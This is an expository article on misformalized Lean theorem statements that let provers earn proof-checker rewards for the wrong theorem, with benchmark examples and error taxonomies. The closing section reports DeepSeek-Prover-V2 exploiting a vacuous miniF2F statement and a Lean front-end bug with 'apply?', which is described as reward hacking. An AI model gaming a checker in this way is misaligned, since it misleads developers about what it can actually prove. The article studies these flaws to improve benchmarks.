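# Misformalized theorem statements as a flaw in formally verified rewards

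## What a proof checker rewards and what it cannot check

A misformalization is a theorem statement that is written in a computer-checkable language but does not express the mathematical claim its author intended. A computer can still verify a correct proof of the statement, but the proof establishes a different claim. Mathematicians who write formal proofs by hand have always had to watch for these errors. These errors now also matter in machine learning, because developers use the results of proof checking to score AI models on benchmarks and to train them. A model gets full credit for proving a statement that is accidentally easy, but no credit when the statement is accidentally false, however good its mathematics is.

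### Lean, Mathlib and the kernel

Programs called proof assistants check such proofs. According to the Lean community's *Lean and its Mathematical Library*, a proof assistant provides a language for defining objects and stating their properties, and it checks proofs of those properties down to their logical foundation. Lean is one such program, and developers increasingly train AI models to write proofs in it. Its main library, Mathlib, defines standard mathematical objects and contains many proved theorems about them.

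Take the fact that every prime greater than 2 is odd. In Lean it looks like this:

```lean
theorem faithful (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h2 : 2 < p) : Odd p := by
  sorry
```

The brackets hold the hypotheses: `p` is a natural number, `p` is prime, and 2 is less than `p`. The labels `hp` and `h2` let a proof refer to the last two. `Odd p` is the conclusion. Mathlib defines both `Prime` and `Odd`, so the line's meaning depends on the library as well as the visible text. `sorry` is a placeholder that lets Lean process the file while the proof is missing. Benchmark problems commonly come in this form, and a prover (a model or system that searches for formal proofs) has to replace `sorry` with a proof. Here the single line `exact hp.odd_of_ne_two h2.ne'` is enough. It cites Mathlib's theorem that every prime other than 2 is odd.

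People and models mostly write Lean proofs with tactics, small programs that transform the current hypotheses and goals one step at a time. Together, the tactics build a proof term, a data structure that holds the whole argument, and a small program inside Lean, the kernel, checks that term. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that a tactic can be arbitrarily complicated without adding to the code that users must trust, because it has to produce a term that the kernel can check. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. According to *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information* (2026), a proof that passes the kernel's check is certain to be of the type that the theorem states, given the definitions that the file imports.

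Lean also checks statements, but only for form. For instance, it rejects a statement that applies a property to the wrong kind of object. Compiling shows only that a statement is a well-formed claim.

### From a problem to a reward

Writing formal statements is slow work for experts. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a recent result of the mathematician Peter Scholze, a team of expert mathematicians needed a month to state the key intermediate theorem in Lean, before proving it (Tan, 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*). Training needs far more statements than people can write at that rate, so developers use autoformalization, in which a model translates informal mathematics into a formal language. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes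 the largest published case, in which a language model turned about 1 million natural-language problems into about 80 million Lean statements for AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover.

AlphaProof then learned from these statements by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program gives the attempt a number (the reward), and training makes the behaviour that led to high rewards more likely. For a prover, the obvious choice is a proof reward, which is 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 if it does not. No human has to grade the proofs, and a fluent but invalid proof gets no reward. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, add that the check always ends within a number of steps that can be bounded in advance, and that its verdict does not depend on how the candidate proof was produced. The model can therefore use any method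 to produce candidate proofs, including guessing.

Some developers use rewards that reflect more than whether a proof succeeds. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) compares a simple success-or-failure reward with one that adds other terms after a success, including a measure of how much progress each tactic makes. AlphaProof's reward is −1 for every tactic it applies, which favours short proofs. Neither reward includes a term for the natural-language problem.

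The path starts with an informal problem, which a person or model translates into a formal statement. A prover produces a candidate proof, the kernel accepts or rejects it, and the training program or benchmark turns the verdict into a reward or a score. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, draw the same path and mark the kernel's check as the "trust boundary". The kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone has to determine by other means whether the informal problem was correct, whether the translation preserved it, and whether the score counts what it should.

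The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the informal problem, because its only inputs are the statement, a proof and the definitions on which they rest. *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, treats "does the theorem have a valid proof" and "what does the theorem statement mean" as separate questions. It describes increasingly strict checks, from the tick marks in the editor to a tool named comparator, which rebuilds a suspect proof in isolation and compares the theorem it proves with a statement in a trusted file. With every check, the user must still assume that the formal statement has its intended meaning. For comparator, this means assuming that whoever wrote the trusted file made no mistake in it.

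A theorem's name doesn't establish what the theorem states, either. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have proved something important, warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Lean will check the proof against the statement, whatever its name.

### The reward paid and the reward intended

Write $I$ for the informal problem, $F$ for the formal statement and $\pi$ for a candidate proof. Training with a proof reward pays

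$$R_{\text{paid}}(\pi, F) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the kernel accepts } \pi \text{ as a proof of } F,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A developer who wants a model that solves problems would like to pay

$$R_{\text{intended}}(\pi, F, I) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the kernel accepts } \pi \text{ as a proof of } F \text{ and } F \text{ is faithful to } I,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

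where a faithful statement is one that expresses the same mathematical claim as the informal problem. Faithfulness does not require a word-for-word match. A mathematician would happily accept `p ≠ 2` in place of `2 < p` in the example, since there are no primes below 2.

When $F$ is faithful the two rewards agree. When it is not, the intended reward is 0 for every proof, while the paid reward is 1 for any proof of $F$ that the kernel accepts. On a given attempt, then, the paid reward can be too high but never too low. That covers payment for the wrong theorem. It does not cover the case in which $F$ is false and has no proof, because there both formulas give 0 whatever the prover does. The loss appears only against a faithful translation $F^{*}$ of the same solvable problem:

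$$\max_{\pi} R_{\text{paid}}(\pi, F) = 0 \quad\text{while}\quad \max_{\pi} R_{\text{paid}}(\pi, F^{*}) = 1.$$

Reading a prover's accepted proofs can reveal when it was rewarded for proving the wrong theorem, but not when a misformalized statement was impossible to prove. Impossible statements produce no accepted proofs, and in the reward record they look the same as problems that were too hard for the prover.

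Here are four unfaithful versions of the theorem about primes. All of them compile.

```lean
theorem dropped (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) : Odd p := by
  sorry

theorem vacuous (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h2 : p < 2) : Odd p := by
  sorry

theorem weakened (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h2 : 2 < p) (h10 : p < 10) :
    Odd p := by
  sorry

theorem stronger (p k : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h2 : 2 < p) : Odd (p ^ k) := by
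  sorry
```

On the faithful version a prover can earn 1, and it deserves it.

The version `dropped` omits the condition that `p` is greater than 2, which makes it false, since 2 is prime and even. No proof of it exists unless Lean's logic is inconsistent, so a prover can earn only 0, even though the problem in words is easy. A training scheme can reduce this problem by also accepting disproofs. AlphaProof had to prove or disprove each statement, and `dropped` has a short disproof (take `p` to be 2). For this reason, Hubert and colleagues count every autoformalized statement as useful practice, however faithful it is to the original problem. On a benchmark that accepts only proofs, the item lowers every prover's score.

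In `vacuous`, the inequality is reversed. No prime is smaller than 2, so the hypotheses contradict each other and any conclusion follows from them. The Lean Language Reference demonstrates this with a file that assumes a falsehood and derives 2 = 5 from it in one step. A prover can get a reward of 1 here, where the intended reward is 0, by deriving a contradiction from `hp` and `h2` without any reasoning about odd numbers. The same argument would prove that `p` is even.

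An extra condition limits `weakened` to primes between 2 and 10. The statement is true and its hypotheses are consistent, but a prover can earn the full reward of 1 by checking 3, 5 and 7. A general proof that ignores the upper bound would earn the same reward, so the reward does not distinguish a prover that can prove all primes above 2 are odd from one that can only check three cases. This hardly matters for an easy fact, but the extra condition may remove all the difficulty from a hard theorem.

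The version `stronger` concerns every power of a prime greater than 2. It is also true, because a product of odd numbers is odd, and setting `k` to 1 gives the original theorem. A prover can earn a reward of 1 for proving it, and the proof also solves the problem in words. Under the strict formula the intended reward is still 0 because the two claims differ, but that is harsh, and a sensible grader might well accept the proof. The risk with a stronger statement is that a prover that could have solved the original problem may fail at the harder one and receive 0.

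The two kinds of error push a benchmark score in opposite directions, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that they can partly cancel within one benchmark. The pass rate may then look plausible even though a fair number of the items are wrong.

### Wrong statements and wrongly accepted proofs

All of this assumes that Lean works correctly. Lean can also have bugs that make it accept a bad proof of a good statement, which is a different fault from misformalizing the statement. In 2025 the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned a trick with the tactic `apply?`. Rute (2025) explains in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that a bug in Lean's front end hid the resulting `sorry`, and the supposed proof never reached the kernel. The kernel has had bugs too, including one that let a malicious program obtain a proof of any theorem. Lean's developers fixed that bug in July 2026, according to The Lean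 Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

Better software fixes faults of that kind, but it doesn't help with `vacuous`, whose proof is valid and which even a flawless kernel would have to accept. Rerunning a wrongly accepted proof through a patched or independent checker can expose the error without reference to the informal problem. Finding a misformalization requires comparing the formal statement with that problem, regardless of the quality of the proof.

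People who verify software knew long before anyone trained a prover that a formal statement can fail to capture what was intended. They prove that a program meets its specification, a formal description of what it should do, so the proof is useful only to the extent that the specification is right. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, where the researchers had to revise the specification many times before it matched the behaviour they wanted.

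Tan ran into the same problem while training a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against conditions written alongside it. The specification for one exercise, about packing cowbells, required only that the answer not be negative. The model's program returned 0 and received the reward. Tan observes that the verifier worked correctly but the specification was too weak to describe the task.

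## How a formal statement comes to say something else

Mistakes in published benchmarks resemble the invented ones in the theorem about primes, but they are much harder to spot. Often only a few symbols are wrong. A mistake's effect on a prover depends largely on whether it is in the hypotheses or the conclusion.

### Conditions in the hypotheses and in the conclusion

A theorem has the form $H \to C$, meaning that the conclusion $C$ holds whenever the hypotheses $H$ hold. Adding a hypothesis weakens the theorem because it then covers fewer cases, while adding a claim to the conclusion strengthens it because there is more to prove. Removing a hypothesis or a claim has the opposite effect. If $H'$ implies $H$ and $C$ implies $C'$, then a proof of $H \to C$ also yields proofs of $H' \to C$ and $H \to C'$.

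| Place of the condition | Adding it | Dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Weaker theorem, vacuous if the hypotheses now conflict | Stronger theorem, possibly false |
| Conclusion | Stronger theorem, possibly false | Weaker theorem, possibly trivial |

Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has two parts. Contestants must prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and then determine when equality occurs. Widely used versions of miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems, include only the inequality:

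```lean
theorem imo_1983_p6 (a b c : ℝ)
  (h₀ : 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c)
  (h₁ : c < a + b) (h₂ : b < a + c) (h₃ : a < b + c) :
  0 ≤ a^2 * b * (a - b) + b^2 * c * (b - c) + c^2 * a * (c - a)
```

A prover gets full credit here without considering equality. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a fuller version beside it, which calls the long expression `d` and has the conclusion `0 ≤ d ∧ (d = 0 ↔ (a = b ∧ b = c))`.

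A formalization can also drop a condition from an existence claim. One textbook exercise is to prove that a group of order 312 has a normal Sylow $p$-subgroup (a largest subgroup whose size is a power of $p$) for some prime $p$ dividing 312. The Lean version states `∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), P.Normal`, without requiring `p` to be prime or to divide 312. A prover can set `p` to 1 and use the one-element subgroup, which is normal in every group. The repair restores both requirements.

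Missing hypotheses are another matter. Exercise 3.8 from Axler's linear algebra textbook starts with a linear map $T$ from a finite-dimensional space $V$ to a space $W$. It asks for a subspace $U$ of $V$ that meets the kernel of $T$ only in 0 and that $T$ maps onto its whole range. ProofNet, a benchmark of 371 undergraduate exercises, states it in Lean 3, the older version of the language. The statement takes vector spaces `V` and `W` over any field `F` and a linear map `L` from `V` to `W`, and concludes:

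```lean
∃ U : submodule F V,
  U ⊓ L.ker = ⊥ ∧   -- U meets the kernel only in 0
  linear_map.range L = range (dom_restrict L U)   -- L maps U onto its whole range
```

The formal statement omits the book's hypothesis that `V` is finite-dimensional, which adding `[finite_dimensional F V]` would restore. The statement is true without it, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, whatever the dimension (`Submodule.exists_isCompl` in Mathlib), and a complement of the kernel is the $U$ that the exercise asks for. Ammanamanchi and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that the result can fail without the hypothesis. The formal statement is more general than the exercise, so a proof of it also solves the exercise.

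In other problems, a missing hypothesis can make the statement false. In a problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, the midpoint of every pair among 997 points in the plane is coloured red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1991 red points. CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, at first did not require the 997 points to be distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one red point, so the statement was false. The repair adds the hypothesis `Function.Injective points`, which makes the points distinct. It also corrects the definition of the red points, which had counted each point as the midpoint of itself and its own copy. If the maintainers had only restored distinctness, the statement would have been true but slightly easier to prove than the original, because the faulty definition added red points.

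A missing goal makes a theorem weaker and therefore easier to prove, but a missing hypothesis makes it stronger. Ammanamanchi and colleagues group the two together as omissions that make a statement weaker and therefore easier, although their example with the 997 points shows that a missing hypothesis can make a theorem false. A stronger theorem is not always harder to prove, since the complement argument for Axler's exercise works equally well with or without finite dimension.

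### Hypotheses that cannot all hold

When the missing condition belongs inside a hypothesis, leaving it out weakens the theorem instead. Suppose a theorem assumes something for every positive $n$, and the translation assumes it for every $n$. The hypothesis is now stronger, so the theorem is weaker, and if the hypothesis cannot hold at $n = 0$, the theorem is vacuous.

This happened in CombiBench with problem C6 from the 2011 IMO Shortlist, the list of candidate problems for that year's contest. The problem concerns an infinite periodic word in the letters $a$ and $b$ whose minimal period $N$ is greater than $2^n$. A finite word $U$ is "ubiquitous" if $Ua$, $Ub$, $aU$ and $bU$ all appear in the infinite word, and the task is to prove that there are at least $n$ such words. These were the hypotheses in an earlier version:

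```lean
(W : ℤ → Fin 2) (n : ℕ+) (N : ℕ) (hN : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
(hW : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The hypothesis `hW'` was meant to express that no smaller number is a period. In Lean, `Function.Periodic W N'` means that shifting the word by `N'` places leaves it unchanged. Shifting by 0 leaves every word unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word. But 0 is also smaller than `N`, and `hW'` therefore asserts that 0 is not a period. A prover can derive the contradiction in a few lines and never look at the definition of a ubiquitous word. The repair is to exclude zero:

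```lean
(hW' : ∀ N', 0 < N' → N' < N → ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

A number-theory item in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, has the same flaw. The problem is to prove that $n$ divides $a_n$ for any sequence in which $\sum_{d \mid n} a_d = 2^n$ for every positive integer $n$. The Lean hypothesis is `∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n`, which includes $n = 0$. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out the extra case but not its consequence. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so at $n = 0$ the hypothesis reduces to $0 = 1$. No sequence satisfies it, so the theorem is vacuous.

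A contradiction can also come from outside the theorem. In April 2025 the company DeepSeek released ProverBench, a set of 325 problems, mostly from textbooks and tutorials. Rute (2025), in *ProverBench*, a discussion thread on the Lean community's forum, asked what quality control DeepSeek had done, and other members began to read the statements. One problem concerns a linear function $T$ with $T(1,0) = 3$ and $T(0,1) = -5$, and asks for a proof that $T(x,y) = 3x - 5y$. Before the lemma to be proved, the Lean file introduces the two given values as axioms:

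```lean
variable (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)

axiom T10 : T (1, 0) = 3

axiom T01 : T (0, 1) = -5
```

An axiom is a claim that Lean accepts without proof. The `variable` line makes `T` an argument of every later declaration that mentions it, so `T10` does not concern one particular function. It asserts that every additive function from pairs of integers to integers takes the value 3 at (1, 0). The function that is 0 everywhere is additive, so the axiom implies 0 = 3. Eric Wieser, a contributor to the thread, proved a falsehood from it in one line. The repair turns the axioms into hypotheses about a single `T`:

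```lean
theorem T_expression (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)
    (h10 : T (1, 0) = 3) (h01 : T (0, 1) = -5) :
    ∀ x y : ℤ, T (x, y) = 3 * x - 5 * y := by
  sorry
```

In the same thread, Alex Meiburg estimated that about a third of ProverBench used axioms. Thomas Zhu said some of these axioms came from multi-part problems, where DeepSeek had stated part (a) as an axiom for use in part (b). Part (a) could have been a hypothesis instead.

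### Variables, domains and definitions

By default, Lean does not always reject a name that nobody has declared. A feature called auto-implicit can add the name to the theorem as a further variable, free to take any value. The feature saves typing for people who write Lean by hand, but it hides mistakes in machine translations. ProverBench's `number_theory__p27` asks for a proof that $4kxy - 1$ never divides $x^m + y^n$ when all the letters stand for positive integers. The Lean version declares `x`, `y`, `k`, `m` and `n` as positive integers. Without its type conversions, the rest of the statement is:

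```lean
(h : ∃ z : PNat, x ^ m + y ^ n = z) :   -- hypothesis
¬((4 * k * x * y - 1) ∣ z)              -- conclusion
```

`PNat` is Mathlib's type of positive integers. The `z` in `h` stands for $x^m + y^n$ only within the brackets. The `z` in the last line is a new, unrelated variable. Niels Voss disproved the statement in Rute's thread by setting the five declared variables to 1 and the stray `z` to 3, since $4 - 1$ divides 3. Deleting `h` and writing $x^m + y^n$ in the conclusion would repair the statement. With the line `set_option autoImplicit false` at the top, the file would not have compiled. Zhu recommends that setting, as do Ammanamanchi and colleagues.

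The same slip can be harmless. Another ProverBench theorem gives the derivative of $e^x$ at $x = e$ as $e^e$. Its `e` is an arbitrary real number instead of the constant 2.718..., but the exponential function is its own derivative everywhere, so the theorem is still true.

Mathlib's arithmetic always returns a value, even where ordinary mathematics leaves an expression undefined. Division by zero gives 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. Division of natural numbers discards the remainder, so the exponent 1/4 in miniF2F's `mathd_algebra_275` equals 0.

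The choice of number system decides whether these conventions come into play. One FormalMath problem compares two sets, $M$ with members $a^2 + 1$ and $N$ with members $b^2 - 4b + 5$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive integers. Since $b^2 - 4b + 5 = (b-2)^2 + 1$, every member of $M$ also belongs to $N$, and $N$ contains 1 as well. The formal version uses natural numbers throughout:

```lean
{x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
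  {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}
```

At $b = 3$ the last expression should equal 2. In Lean, 9 − 12 is 0 for natural numbers, so the expression equals 5, which is also its smallest value for any $b$. The number 2 is therefore in the left-hand set but not the right-hand one, and the statement is false. Declaring the variables as integers fixes the statement.

A library definition may also differ from what a mathematician has in mind. After Liu (2025) announced the combinatorics benchmark *CombiBench* on the Lean forum, Joseph Myers, who maintains a collection of formalized IMO problems, found three problems in it that used `ℝ × ℝ` for the plane. Mathlib measures distance in `ℝ × ℝ` by the larger of the two coordinate differences, not by the Pythagorean formula. In IMO 2018 Problem 4, one player must place red stones on a 20-by-20 grid so that no two are $\sqrt{5}$ apart. With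 Mathlib's distance, grid points are always a whole number apart, so the rule forbids nothing and the player can place 200 stones, when the correct answer is 100. Myers recommends `EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 2)`, which has the ordinary distance. Liu replied that the team had considered the issue and had chosen its formulation for other reasons, but would discuss it again. Another member of the team said that at least two people had reviewed every problem before the release.

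Integrals cause a similar mix-up. The answer to a FormalMath problem is an indefinite integral with the usual "$+\,C$". In Mathlib, the notation `∫ x, f x` means a definite integral, which is a single number, and the `C` on the other side of the equation becomes a free variable.

Several such errors can meet in one short statement. ProverBench's `number_theory__p28` concerns the product of $k^2 + 1$ for $k$ from 1 to $p - 1$, where $p$ is prime. According to the English text, dividing this product by $p$ leaves remainder 4 if $p$ is 3 more than a multiple of 4, and remainder 0 if $p$ is 1 more than such a multiple. For a prime `p`, the Lean version claims:

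```lean
let N := (range (p - 1)).prod (λ k => k^2 + 1);   -- the product
if p % 4 = 3 then N % p = 4 else N % p = 0        -- its remainder
```

Voss disproved it with $p = 2$. The English text makes no claim about that prime, but the Lean version's `else` covers it. There is also an indexing error: `range (p - 1)` runs from 0 to $p - 2$, so the product lacks its last factor, and for $p = 7$ the remainder is 2 instead of 4. Even the English version fails at $p = 3$, because division by 3 cannot leave a remainder of 4. A correct statement has to repair all three:

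```lean
theorem repaired (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) :
    let N := (Finset.Icc 1 (p - 1)).prod (fun k => k ^ 2 + 1)
    (p % 4 = 3 → N % p = 4 % p) ∧ (p % 4 = 1 → N % p = 0) := by
  sorry
```

### Problems that are false before translation

If a problem is false, a perfect translation of it is also false. ProverBench's `elementary_algebra__p1` concerns a polynomial $P$ of degree $n$ for which $P(i)$ is the remainder of $i$ on division by 2, for $i = 0, 1, \dots, n$. The stated conclusion is that $P(n+1)$ is 1 if $n$ is even and 0 if $n$ is odd. Rute suggested checking the smallest cases. For $n = 1$, the conditions $P(0) = 0$ and $P(1) = 1$ force $P(x) = x$, so $P(2) = 2$, not 0.

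Another ProverBench problem gives the integer solutions of $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4xy$ by the formula $x + u\sqrt{3} = (2 + \sqrt{3})^n$, where $u$ stands for $y - 2x$. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that the source had swapped two letters and that the left-hand side should be $u + x\sqrt{3}$. The solution $x = 1$, $y = 4$ confirms this, since it gives $u = 2$ and so $u + x\sqrt{3} = 2 + \sqrt{3}$, which is the case $n = 1$. The Lean version also never requires `u` to equal `y - 2 * x`, but adding that equation would still leave the theorem false because of the swapped letters.

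A single item can also contain both a source error and a translation error, with different effects. `number_theory__p26` claims that every real number $\alpha$ has infinitely many approximations $p/q$, with $p$ and $q$ positive integers, that are less than $1/q^2$ away from it. The claim is false for $\alpha = -2$, since no positive fraction comes within 2 of it. Voss noticed that the Lean version also doesn't require the approximations to be different, so a prover could reuse a single pair. Restricting $\alpha$ to positive numbers would remove the falsehood but leave a statement much weaker than the theorem about infinitely many approximations.

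### What each error does to the prover

These errors fall into five groups by their logical effect. A weakened statement is one that follows easily from the faithful one, but proving the faithful one from it takes real mathematical work. The definition depends on difficulty because formal logic treats any two true statements as equivalent.

| Effect | What a prover can earn | Examples |
|---|---|---|
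| Vacuous | 1, by deriving a contradiction | Shortlist problem C6, the linear map $T$ |
| Weakened | 1, for less than the problem asks | IMO 1983 Problem 6, the group of order 312 |
| Different | 1, for solving another problem | IMO 1981 Problem 6 |
| False | 0, unless the scheme also rewards disproofs | `number_theory__p27`, the 997 points, the sets $M$ and $N$ |
| Harder than intended | 1, after extra work | `amc12b_2021_p3` |

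IMO 1981 Problem 6 defines a function $f(x, y)$ by three rules and asks for $f(4, 1981)$. The miniF2F version requires a proof that $f(4, y+1) = 2^{f(4,y)+3} - 3$. A contestant would probably prove this formula along the way, but it is not the number the problem asks for.

For a statement that is harder than intended, `amc12b_2021_p3` in miniF2F is a clear case. It assumes that

$$2 + \cfrac{1}{1 + \cfrac{1}{2 + \cfrac{2}{3 + x}}} = \frac{144}{53}$$

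and asks for a proof that $x = 3/4$. On paper, the equation itself rules out values of $x$ that make a denominator zero. Lean assigns the left-hand side a value at those points too, for instance 8/3 at $x = -3$, and a prover has to check that none of them gives 144/53. The statement is still true, but Deming Xu could not get DeepSeek's prover to solve it and found a proof by treating the cases separately.

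Myers's rule for such problems depends on where the division occurs. If an expression with a limited domain appears in a hypothesis, he adds a hypothesis that its arguments lie within the domain. If it appears in the conclusion, he adds that requirement to the conclusion, since the original problem implicitly asks for it. He allows either addition to be left out when it is obvious.

The same kind of error can have different effects in different statements. A missing condition left Axler's exercise true, made the claim about 997 points false, and made the theorem about divisors vacuous. An undeclared variable ruined `number_theory__p27` but had no effect on the statement about the derivative of $e^x$. Someone has to work through the particular statement to find out what an error does.

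Few projects have counted the effects of misformalization. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a benchmark of 7,559 statements, many of them open research problems, maintained by Google DeepMind with outside contributors. An audit of 100 of its statements that were not open problems found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven had minor changes of meaning and were at least as difficult as intended, 4 were unprovable, and 3 were weakened. At most 2 of the weakened statements allowed a trivial shortcut. The collection is carefully reviewed, and 14 is a lower bound. ProverBench, with its contradictory axioms, probably has a larger share of statements for which a trivial proof earns the reward.

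### Two taxonomies

*Formal Conjectures* reports that the benchmark's maintainers had fixed 291 misformalizations, and it sorts them by origin into three levels containing six types. At the translation level, the informal statement is accurate and explicit, but the formalizer makes a mistake. At the underspecified level, the informal statement is accurate but leaves out a detail. At the source level, the informal text itself differs from what its author intended.

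| Level | Type | What goes wrong | Fixed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | The formalizer misjudges how Lean parses an expression | 9 (3%) |
| Translation | Semantic | The formalizer overlooks how Lean represents a type or an operation | 103 (35%) |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The formalizer chooses a wrong quantifier or connective, or omits a stated hypothesis | 140 (48%) |
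| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | The source relies on conventions that specialists take for granted | 23 (8%) |
| Source | Reporting | The statement changed as people repeated it, usually through a typo | 15 (5%) |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a mathematical error or is clearly not as intended | 1 (0.3%) |

A misplaced bracket caused the syntactic error in Paul Erdős's problem 1054, which asks whether the upper limit of $f(n)/n$ is infinite for a certain whole-number function $f$.

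```lean
atTop.limsup (fun n ↦ (f n : EReal) / n = ⊤)   -- before
atTop.limsup (fun n ↦ (f n : EReal) / n) = ⊤   -- after
```

Here `⊤` stands for infinity. Before the repair, the brackets enclosed the whole equation, so Lean took the upper limit of a sequence of truth values. The line compiled because Mathlib defines upper limits for truth values too. The question became whether $f(n)/n$ is itself infinite for infinitely many $n$, which is impossible because a quotient of finite numbers is finite.

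One semantic error in the repository was in a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The definition required `Odd (f.coeff i)` for every natural number `i`. Mathlib sets coefficients above the polynomial's degree to 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. The repair restricts `i` to the degree or below. Every theorem that uses a faulty definition has the same fault, even if the theorem's own text is correct.

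Erdős problem 944, which asks whether graphs with certain properties exist, was formalized incorrectly. The formal statement fixed the vertex set `V` in advance, so an answer would have had to work for every choice of `V`. The corrected statement puts `V` inside the "there exists".

A problem on a list by the mathematician Ben Green relies on an implicit convention. The question is whether, for any two sets $A$ and $B$ of whole numbers from 1 to $N$, each with at least $N^{0.49}$ members, some sum $a + b$ must be composite. Green means this for sufficiently large $N$, but the formalizer wrote it for all $N \geq 1$. With $N = 1$, both sets can be $\{1\}$ and the only sum is 2, so the answer is trivially no.

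The source-level examples required someone to consult the literature. In Erdős problem 918, a 1968 paper by Erdős and András Hajnal requires certain subgraphs to have a chromatic number of at most $\aleph_0$, the smallest infinite size. A 1969 paper by Erdős leaves out the "at most". A draft formalization followed the later wording, and people and AlphaProof exposed the ambiguity by finding trivial solutions. The one mathematical error is in Erdős problem 728, whose source omitted an upper bound and a restriction to small values of a parameter. Without the bound, the problem as written was trivial.

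Ammanamanchi and colleagues classify faults by the stage at which they enter a benchmark and by the repair they need. They group translation errors under "fidelity" and add one category for evaluation loopholes and another for faults of maintenance and sources. Fidelity has four parts: specification errors, which omit content or add constraints; formalization errors, which misstate the content that is there; domain and definition mismatches, which use the wrong type or concept; and Lean encoding, which covers the arithmetic conventions.

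The two schemes classify the same errors differently. Axler's exercise and the problem with 997 points are both specification errors for Ammanamanchi and colleagues, because both repairs add a missing condition. Under the definitions in *Formal Conjectures*, the exercise is a misrepresentation, since the textbook states that $V$ has finite dimension, while the 997 points fall under implicit conventions, since the contest problem leaves distinctness unstated. Anyone who reads the exercise carefully can fix the misrepresentation, but fixing the contest problem requires knowing what its author took for granted. *Formal Conjectures* gives false source problems their own level, whereas Ammanamanchi and colleagues put them under maintenance, along with software updates that break old files.

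The paper's distinction between specification and formalization is also hard to apply. Its main table lists missing subgoals under formalization, while its appendix lists them under specification. Neither scheme sorts flaws by logical effect, so readers can't tell from a label whether a flaw made the reward too easy to earn or impossible to earn.

The percentages from *Formal Conjectures* describe errors that people found and fixed in one collection of mostly research-level mathematics. Proof attempts readily expose false and trivial statements, so subtler changes of meaning may be more common than the counts suggest. The large share of misrepresentation still matters for designing checks, because many of these errors can't be found from the formal statement alone. A program that knows Lean's pitfalls could look for many of the syntactic and semantic errors without seeing the original problem,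 but these make up only 38% of the fixed cases. Omitting a hypothesis or misplacing a quantifier often leaves a sensible theorem, and the error is then visible only when the theorem is compared with the original text.

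## What wrong statements do to a prover in training

### A proof from 1 = 1/5

In May 2025, Thomas Zhu told the members of Rute's forum thread about a miniF2F problem that two leading provers had handled differently. The problem, `mathd_algebra_275`, gives $(\sqrt[4]{11})^{3x-3} = 1/5$ and asks for the value of $(\sqrt[4]{11})^{6x+2}$, which is $121/25$. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved the Lean version, while a rival model, Kimina-Prover, did not. The Kimina team's copy of the benchmark had this statement:

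```lean
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25 := by sorry
```

The exponent `1 / 4` is 0 because Lean treats it as natural-number division. Since $11^0$ is 1 and every power of 1 is 1, the hypothesis `h` reduces to 1 = 1/5, which is false, so the theorem is vacuous. Writing `(1 : ℝ) / 4` would restore the intended fraction.

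The conclusion reduces to 1 = 121/25, which is also false, so a prover can reach it only through the contradiction in `h`. The pen-and-paper argument rewrites $6x+2$ as $2(3x-3)+8$ and multiplies $(1/5)^2$ by $(\sqrt[4]{11})^8 = 121$. In the Lean version the last factor is 1, so a prover that follows this argument gets stuck there. Zhu pointed out that the single line `norm_num at h`, which simplifies the numbers in `h`, is enough to prove the theorem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proof used `exfalso`, which replaces the goal with `False` and leaves only a contradiction to find.

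Zhu conjectured that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 "may have learned to recognize and exploit some formalization errors" during reinforcement learning. The proof shows that the model used the error, but not where it learned to do so. People routinely use `exfalso` and `norm_num at h` to dismiss impossible cases, so the model could have learned them from human proofs. Rute also recalled that the first DeepSeek-Prover paper described tests for false and vacuous statements. If DeepSeek screened the later model's training data in the same way, the model had fewer such errors to learn from. In support of Zhu's conjecture, the model did learn a different shortcut, the `apply?` trick, which *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) lists as reward hacking.

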